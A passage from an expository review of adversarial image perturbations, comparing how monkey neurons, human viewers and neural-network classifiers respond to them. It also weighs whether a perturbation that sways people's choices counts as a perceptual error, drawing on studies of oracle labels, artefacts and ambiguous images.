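Yuan and colleagues describe networks' thresholds as over 100 times lower than people's when the starting picture was a face. That ratio compares squared changes; in brightness levels, people needed about 19 times as much change as networks in one direction and 11 times as much in the other. Even these ratios probably overstate how robust people are, because the researchers could optimise the attacks on networks much more thoroughly than those on people.

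The ensemble attack had almost no effect on people or on the recorded neurons when the starting picture was a human face. The attack through the model of neurons used only one network but was much more effective on people. It was less effective on the neurons than on people, and a classifier that read the responses of two monkeys' neurons labelled only 19% of those pictures as monkey faces.

People were much easier to influence than networks when the starting picture was noise. The comparison is uneven, because people knew they were looking for faces, while the networks had to prefer "human" to 1,000 other categories. Still, people readily see faces in noise, and the ensemble attack made little use of this. At the smallest change, the best methods made people report a face in about 60% of pictures, compared with about 15% for the ensemble attack. This result fits the selection argument's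 prediction that an attack designed for networks can miss something to which people are especially sensitive.

The effective changes did contain category features. Blending added parts of a real face, and the translation network was trained to produce the other kind of face. The attack that used a model of neurons was designed to produce the response to a typical monkey face, and Yuan and colleagues used smoothing and small random shifts to suppress fine noise. The method therefore favoured visible features of a face over patterns that would suggest a flaw in human vision.

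### Large neural responses to small changes

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for much smaller changes. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. Each day they created adversarial images using a model of the sites, showed them to the monkey, and retrained the model on the new responses. From the second day to the sixth, the effect of the smallest perturbations increased 2.7-fold.

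They measured the sensitivity of a site as

average over pictures of the largest response change found / standard deviation of its responses to unaltered pictures.

Units near the output of an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, while units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive. The monkey's true sensitivity may be higher than measured, because the researchers had to attack an imperfect model of its neurons but could attack the networks directly.

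With a total change of about 4, which averages 2.6 brightness levels, a picture from a site's least preferred category drew as strong a response as one from its favourite. At a total change of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for favourite categories. The pictures that caused these stronger responses usually did not resemble the favourite category.

At a total change of 1, people who saw the original and altered pictures for a tenth of a second each told them apart with only 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The test did not measure whether the change influenced which category they chose.

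Of the neural studies, this one comes closest to finding a bug, because it combined very small changes with strong responses and no obvious category feature. But a response in one small group of neurons is not a perceptual error. *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* (Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog, 2022) mainly objects that a visual system can be robust even if its individual neurons are not. Many neurons may represent a category together, so changing one neuron's response need not change what the animal sees. For example, if a decision averaged the responses of 1,000 independent and equally important sites, shifting one site's response by 4 standard deviations would shift the average by only 0.13 of the average's standard deviation.

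Guo and colleagues recognised the gap between neurons and behaviour. They suggested that either primate recognition is less robust than it seems or a later stage corrects the errors.

In 2025, Gaziv and colleagues showed that small changes to images can also control several sites at once. They ran six experiments on three monkeys, usually with about ten sites in IT. Using a model based on a robust network, they altered photographs to produce a chosen pattern of activity with as little other change as possible. Across four experiments, the intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended change. In one example, activity at each of three targeted sites rose by an average of between 3.5 and 5.4 standard deviations, at least as much as the site's whole normal range.

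The alterations looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers, and their structure seemed to vary with both the photograph and the target. The researchers did not report that the alterations resembled any category, and most of the targets did not correspond to one. One set of target patterns spelled out the logo of their university, MIT. They did not test whether the monkeys' perception changed, and suggested that many different states of IT may produce similar percepts. If so, even a large and precisely controlled neural response may not mislead anyone.

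### Bugs in the model of the brain

An attack on a model of the brain can also exploit bugs in the model. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared models based on an ordinary network with models based on a robust one. Both kinds predicted how face-patch sites respond to natural photographs about equally well. They then used each kind of model to turn ten photographs into series of pictures meant to raise or lower a site's activity in 11 steps.

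The correlation between intended and measured activity was 0.855 for the robust model and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. By eye, the robust model's changes seemed to emphasise the contours of faces, while the ordinary model's relied more on hair and fur texture. The more effective changes therefore looked somewhat like category features. But nobody asked viewers to identify them, and the activity was measured in areas that specialise in faces.

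Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, extends the project to five monkeys and models based on ten networks, and reports that the pictures from robust networks again controlled neurons more reliably and looked more shape-like. Wang (2025), in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, describes another experiment from the project, in which the researchers made pictures that should excite a neuron according to the ordinary model but suppress it according to the robust model. The pictures lowered the neurons' activity, as the robust model predicted.

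Prince and colleagues extended this comparison in 2026. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results and explains how a model can predict neurons' activity well but fail to control it. The models that failed tended to add fine detail, which varies little among natural photographs, so a model can give it far too much weight without making noticeably worse predictions.

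Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse pattern with a variance of 1. The model correctly gives this pattern a weight of 1, but also gives a weight of 3 to a fine pattern with a variance of 0.0001. On natural photographs, this mistake adds only 3² × 0.0001 = 0.0009, or less than 0.1%, to the variance of the predictions. But an attack that follows the model's weights changes the fine pattern three times as much as the coarse one, so it changes the neuron's response only 32% as much as an attack of the same total size that follows the correct weights.

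Failed attacks are hard to interpret. If a perturbation designed for a model of human vision did not affect people, people might lack the weakness, or the attack might have exploited a bug in the model instead. Successful attacks made with robust models are also a biased sample. These models rely less on brittle patterns, so their attacks may tend to reveal features that primates use and miss brittle bugs in primate vision.

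### Evidence that would show a shared flaw

To demonstrate a shared flaw, researchers would need a pattern that moves both people and networks towards a category but does not help to predict that category in natural images. They could test people with the two-question design of Veerabadran and colleagues' Experiment 4. To check whether the pattern transfers between machines, they could test it on networks that were not used to create it.

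Testing whether the pattern is predictive is harder. One option is the fixed-target relabelling experiment, in which researchers would train one set of new networks on the perturbed pictures and another on the same pictures without perturbations, using the same shifted labels for both. If the perturbations contain predictive patterns, the first set should assign the correct labels to unaltered photographs more often than the second. A shared flaw should give the first set no advantage.

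A perturbation could still contain a useful pattern that the new networks failed to learn because the visible content was easier to learn. Researchers should also identify an internal network response that the perturbation increases, and measure how useful that response is for predicting the labels of ordinary photographs. For a shared flaw, its usefulness should be close to zero. The photographs should come from several independent collections, because a pattern may predict a label in ImageNet only because of how people chose its pictures.

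Both checks would have to use the part of the perturbation that influences people. Otherwise, a perturbation that combines a faint ear that sways people with a meaningless pattern that fools networks could be mistaken for evidence of a shared flaw. Researchers could separate the parts, as in the proposed test of recognisable content, and check whether the same part affects both people and networks.

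Finding a bug that only people have would require an attack that learns from people's answers. Guo and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind, which they call adversarial psychophysics. Researchers would fit a model to people's choices, use it to design new perturbations, and update it after each round. If the resulting pattern reliably shifted new viewers' choices but had no effect on networks and did not predict the category in natural images, it would be good evidence of a human bug. To look for individual vulnerabilities, researchers would have to fit the model to one person and test the perturbations on that person and on others.

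## Whether a swayed choice is an adversarial error

Whether a perturbation that sways people's choices also leads them into error depends on the question they were answering and on what the altered picture shows.

### A sceptical argument

A sceptic can accept all the comparison results of Veerabadran and colleagues and still deny that they reveal any adversarial vulnerability in people:

1. A person is adversarially vulnerable only if altered images lead that person into error.
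2. The perturbations that sway people add real features of the target class.
3. A picture with added features of a class is more like that class than the same picture without them.
4. Therefore, someone who picks that picture as the more cat-like one is right, and the choice shows no vulnerability.

If two parcels are identical except that one has a feather taped to it, that one is heavier, even if someone asked to choose feels that they are guessing. On the sceptic's view, the omelet perturbed towards "cat" is likewise very slightly more cat-like, so choosing it is correct. By that standard, a network was more accurate than people at the smallest perturbation budget. It was right on 85.3% of trials, while people were right on 52% and mistaken on the other 48%.

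### Whether vulnerability requires error

Elsayed and colleagues agree with the first premise. They adopt the definition of adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and reject two common additions to it.

One requirement is that the change must be imperceptible. They argue that this would rule out human cases in advance, because changing a person's classification changes what that person perceives. The other requirement is that the machine's answer must differ from a human's, which would mean that people could never be wrong. Their counterexample is deciding whether a number is prime, where a machine should give the correct answer even if a hurried person might give a different one.

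Some researchers still define adversarial perturbations partly by their lack of effect on people. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) describes them as intended to be "imperceptible or harmless to a human observer". *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* suggests that changes of 8 levels may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks. This requirement makes sense for systems whose human operators might spot tampering. But if a perturbation must be harmless to people to count as adversarial, one that sways a person is just a failed attack on a machine.

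The best objection to the first premise is that steering people's choices can exploit a weakness even when no answer is wrong. If a perturbation leads more shoppers to pick one of two equally good kettles, no shopper has made a mistake, but the seller has gained sales through something the shoppers did not notice. The sceptic can reply that flattering light does the same, and that if influence were enough, every effective advertisement would be an adversarial example. This reply defends the premise as an account of the technical term, but it does not show that influence without error is harmless.

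### Who decides what a picture shows

Researchers need to know the right answer before they can call another one a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues used the label that people had given the unaltered photograph. They assumed that small perturbations do not change the true class, and noted that people with unlimited time generally still give the original label. They checked this for a spider image that hurried viewers often called a snake, using an email survey of 13 participants after the experiment.

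This standard works because the judges are better placed to see the image than the people they judge. If a perturbation sways people with unlimited viewing time, no one is better placed to correct them. Asking more people to look cannot settle whether they are wrong or what the picture shows has changed. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that studies of unhurried viewers will need a better source of truth than human labels.

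One possible standard for the correct answer is what the camera photographed. If it was pointing at a spider, no later editing can change that. But this standard gives strange results when the changes are large. Borji reverses the usual attack by requiring a change of at least a certain size while the network keeps its original answer. At a total change of 16 on CIFAR-10, the attacked network still gave the original label every time, while a second network recognised only 48.5% of the pictures. By this standard, the attacked network was always right, even when the object had become coloured noise, but Borji counts this as a failure of the network.

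Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put the problem formally. They imagine a labelling oracle, O, which gives the true label of any picture or places it in a "garbage class" if it has none. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any picture x that an attacker has designed so that

f(x) ≠ O(x),

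where f(x) is the classifier's answer. Since nobody has such an oracle, researchers usually allow only small changes and assume that the true label stays the same.

Tramèr and colleagues tested that assumption on handwritten digits, using 40 human judges. They altered 100 digits, and at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label for 55 of them. The successful alterations changed about 26 pixels on average. They also tested a network with a mathematical guarantee that at least 87% of its answers would be correct and stay the same under changes of up to 0.4 of the brightness range. On another set of altered digits within that limit, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the judges only about 60% of the time. The guarantee held, but the network often kept its original answer when a change had turned one digit into another.

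A better measure of distance would not easily solve this. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a measure that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as classifying the pictures perfectly. Keeping the change to a picture small therefore does not, by itself, guarantee that its true class stays the same.

In practice, people serve as the oracle, so researchers can score the same answer in opposite ways. Gaziv and colleagues counted "bird" as an error if the starting photograph showed a dog, and they put the word "error" in quotation marks. Bartoldson and colleagues would call the altered picture invalid if people could no longer see the dog. Removing invalid pictures from their test raised the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and their estimate of average human accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%. The choice of standard therefore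 accounted for about six points of apparent human error.

### Predictive patterns that may be artefacts

The obvious objection to the second premise is that nobody has shown which part of a subtle perturbation sways people, or that this part is a real feature of the target class. The sceptic can make a weaker claim instead. Perturbations that transfer well usually contain patterns that help classify ordinary photographs, and a pattern that predicts cats is surely a real feature of cat pictures, even if nobody can name it.

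Cameron Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* gives a reason to doubt that last step. Participants in the debate about bugs and features tend to sort every pattern into noise or signal. Buckner borrows a third category, the artefact, from signal processing. An artefact often helps with prediction, so it is not random noise. But it arises partly from the way a system records or processes its input, and it may not be a feature of the world that anyone wants to track.

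A lens flare, for example, shows where a light source is and how bright it is, but its shape depends on the lens. Buckner also describes having visual migraines during a stay in Germany, but only when cycling through one forest, where flickering sunlight probably triggered them. The shimmering blind spot perfectly predicted when he was in the forest, but it wasn't part of the forest. In the Gibbs phenomenon, a more technical example, a sum of smooth waves that approximates a sudden jump overshoots next to it. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but is misleading about its height.

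An artefact can meet Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful feature. Their relabelling experiment is good evidence that perturbations contain something predictive, but it therefore cannot distinguish features of cats from artefacts of how networks process pictures of cats. If people respond to an artefact, the second premise is true only in the sense that the pattern predicts the class.

Buckner does not conclude that non-robust features are artefacts. Some birds see real colour contrasts in plumage that most people cannot see. Whether something is an artefact also depends on the purpose. Lens flares are often unwanted, but the director of a *Star Trek* film in which one fan counted 721 of them had wanted them.

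Buckner recommends tracing each kind of pattern to its cause and checking whether the pattern reappears under very different methods. Transfer between networks is a partial check of this kind, but it is weaker than it seems when the networks have learned from the same photographs. Non-robust features also proved much less useful to networks trained without labels.

### Evidence for a category and likeness to it

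An image can contain more evidence for a category without being more like it, but the third premise treats the two as the same. In Nakkiran's example, a bluer, more sky-like photograph of a dog contains a little more evidence for "airplane", but the dog does not seem any more like an airplane.

The sceptic's best reply is that the question is comparative, so when two pictures are otherwise identical, even a slight relevant difference makes one the better answer. Sky, for example, may well be part of what people mean by "airplane-like". This reply is convincing for an added ear or patch of fur. But for a pattern that nobody can recognise, the sceptic would have to say that a picture is more cat-like if people tend to judge it so. No result could then count against the premise, because whichever omelet picture most people chose would be the more cat-like one.

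Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion applies only to questions about likeness. In the brief-viewing experiment, however, people had to say whether a picture showed a spider or a snake. Faint scales planted in the picture would be real evidence for "snake", but "snake" would still be the wrong answer.

Networks should be judged by the same standard as people. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks also respond to patterns that really do predict the target class, yet a network that labels a panda "gibbon" is generally considered mistaken. If a person who finds one omelet more cat-like is not making an error because the features are real, neither is a network that ranks the two pictures the same way. But when the question is what the picture shows, the presence of real features does not make either one's answer correct.

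### Criteria that do not need a true label

Because the true class is hard to establish, researchers might look for another sign of vulnerability, such as a response that is large relative to the change in the image. Gaziv and colleagues reason this way when they describe large human reactions to small changes as "bugs".

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a picture's content has changed. Tramèr and colleagues show that a total change of 19 can replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A viewer ought to react strongly to the pineapple. A weak response can also be a fault. On digits that people relabelled after changes to a few pixels, an ordinary network agreed with the new human labels 80% of the time, but networks built to resist attack agreed only 27–58%.

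It is easier to measure whether an attacker controls a choice than whether the choice is an error. The attacker names a target in advance, and researchers check whether people choose it more often than they otherwise would. Attackers have slight control over people's choices in the omelet task and a high degree of control with robust-network perturbations. But control is not sufficient for error, because an honest illustrator also controls what viewers report.

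Finally, a swayed choice could count as an adversarial error if it works against the person's own purposes. A hiker who mistakes a harmless snake for a stick loses nothing, but the same mistake with a venomous snake could be fatal. This criterion also separates attacks from the perturbations that Talbot and colleagues used to help novices identify moths. However, an experiment with no stakes cannot show harm. Participants who had to choose between two omelets had no purpose beyond completing the task, which they could do with either answer.

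### Five cases

The table applies the criteria to three experimental cases and two simpler ones. In the fourth case, someone paints clearly visible dog ears on a photograph of a cat.

| Case | Wrong by the original label? | Response large for the change? | Does the attacker control the choice? | Against the person's purposes? | Adversarial error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider briefly seen as a snake | Yes, and unhurried viewers can confirm it | Fairly large, though the change is visible | Yes | Yes, if the person needs to know which it is | Yes, in hurried viewers |
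| Two omelets judged for cat-likeness | No, because both are still omelets | No, both are small | Slightly | Not in the experiment | Not shown |
| A robust-network image that most people assign to the target class | Yes, but the label may no longer fit | Large in pixel terms, perhaps not in content | Yes | Only if the person needs to know the original class | Only if the original class is still what the picture shows |
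| Dog ears painted on a cat | "Dog" is wrong; "more dog-like" is right | No, the change is obvious | Yes | Only if the person is trying to identify the animal | No for likeness; "dog" would be an ordinary case of being deceived by a disguise |
| An image midway between two categories | There may be no original label | Large, as expected near a boundary | Easily | Rarely, as neither answer is clearly wrong | No |

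The spider is the clearest error because the picture shows a spider whatever the hurried viewer answers. Real snake-like features in the picture would explain why someone answered "snake", but the answer would still be wrong. Elsayed and colleagues can therefore claim to have fooled people, though only those who had very little time.

In the omelet task, people's preference is evidence that the perturbation influenced them, but not that they made an error. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that neither choice conflicts with the picture's true class, and they call the question "seemingly nonsensical". If it has no right answer, people cannot get it wrong. If the sceptic's argument succeeds, those who followed the perturbation got it right.

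The robust-network image is harder to judge because it can resemble either the spider or the painted cat. Addepalli and colleagues distinguish "oracle-invariant" perturbations, which leave the true label alone, from "oracle-sensitive" ones, which change it. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that attacks on an ordinary classifier are oracle-invariant and attacks on a robust one are oracle-sensitive. If the same holds for photographs, the perturbations that influence people most are also the most likely to have changed the correct label. Researchers could test this by letting people examine each picture for as long as they like and describe everything in it. Choosing "bird" was an error if they describe a dog with some bird-like markings, but not if they describe a bird, because the perturbation has then changed what the picture shows.

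### Images with no settled answer

Recent studies of ambiguous images show how much influence and disagreement can occur without any clear error. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, generated pictures that range from duck to rabbit. They mixed the numerical codes that an image generator uses for the two phrases:

code = (1 − α) · code for "a duck" + α · code for "a rabbit".

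They made 300 pictures, with α between 0.3 and 0.7, and asked people and eight image classifiers to choose between the two animals. They estimated the value of α at which each was equally likely to give either answer. For people, this value was closer to the midpoint of 0.5, while the classifiers tended to favour "rabbit". The classifiers' answers also generally changed more sharply as α increased. In a second series, from elephant to rabbit, people were again closer to the midpoint, although the classifiers' biases were smaller.

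These results do not show that the classifiers were wrong. A value of 0.5 is the midpoint of the generator's codes, but the resulting picture may not be half duck and half rabbit. Hu and colleagues use the midpoint as a common reference and describe the differences as misalignment between people and machines. As in the decision model, a small change should also have its greatest effect near a switching point, where nothing else favours either answer. We would therefore expect a viewer who weighs the evidence properly to react strongly to a small change in a borderline picture.

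In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei and colleagues generated digits meant to divide people between two readings, such as 3 and 7. They counted a digit as a success if the two readings together received at least 80% of answers and each received at least 10%. A related study, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025), applies the approach to facial expressions, using faces that a network rates as likely to show both fear and surprise.

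Wei and colleagues tested their personalised digits, each meant to make two people disagree, on 18 participants. Compared with the original collection, the share of digits that split a pair between the two intended readings rose by only 3 percentage points. Among those digits, the share on which each person gave the reading intended for them rose by 12 points. This is modest control over individual choices, but neither person is necessarily wrong, because nobody wrote the digit and it has no intended value.

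Reznik and colleagues also used generated pictures with no original photograph behind them, but people largely agreed about what these showed. Their agreement is a reasonable standard for judging a network that is meant to categorise as people do, though it cannot reveal a mistake that most people share. Reznik and colleagues therefore write about alignment with human categories and do not treat the majority's answer as the truth.

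### How researchers described the results

The researchers' public claims have varied in how strongly they imply error. In the title of their 2018 paper, Elsayed and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples "fool" time-limited humans, a fair word for the spider example. In the title of their 2024 article for general readers, Elsayed and Mozer wrote that altered images "trick" machines but only "influence" people. They explained that neither picture in their example looked anything like a cat and that people still clearly saw the original object.

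That wording fits the evidence well, with one exception. Elsayed and Mozer call the rate at which people chose the predicted picture a "perceptual bias" and suggest that brain activity may register "a hint of cat" in a vase of flowers, but the experiments did not establish whether the perturbation changed what people perceived or how they guessed.

Gaziv and colleagues used the more dramatic metaphor of "wormholes" between human percepts. It fits in that the changes were small relative to the typical distance between photographs. But if the altered picture now shows a bird, its content has changed a great deal, and people who see a bird are correct. They also warn that malicious actors could subtly disrupt people's perception without consent, and mention possible benefits such as faster visual learning.

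The most serious warnings are about influencing people, whether or not they make an error. Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make them seem more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the concern in 2023, adding that a weak effect on individuals could be reliable across a population. They said they had not tested practical consequences, and they left open whether an attack could target an impression such as trustworthiness.

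The size of any such effect would depend on how strongly people already favored one option. In the decision model, the perturbation that produced a 52% preference at the smallest budget would shift 20,000 choices in a million if people had no other reason to prefer either option. If only 2.3% would otherwise have chosen the target, the same perturbation would shift about 2,800.
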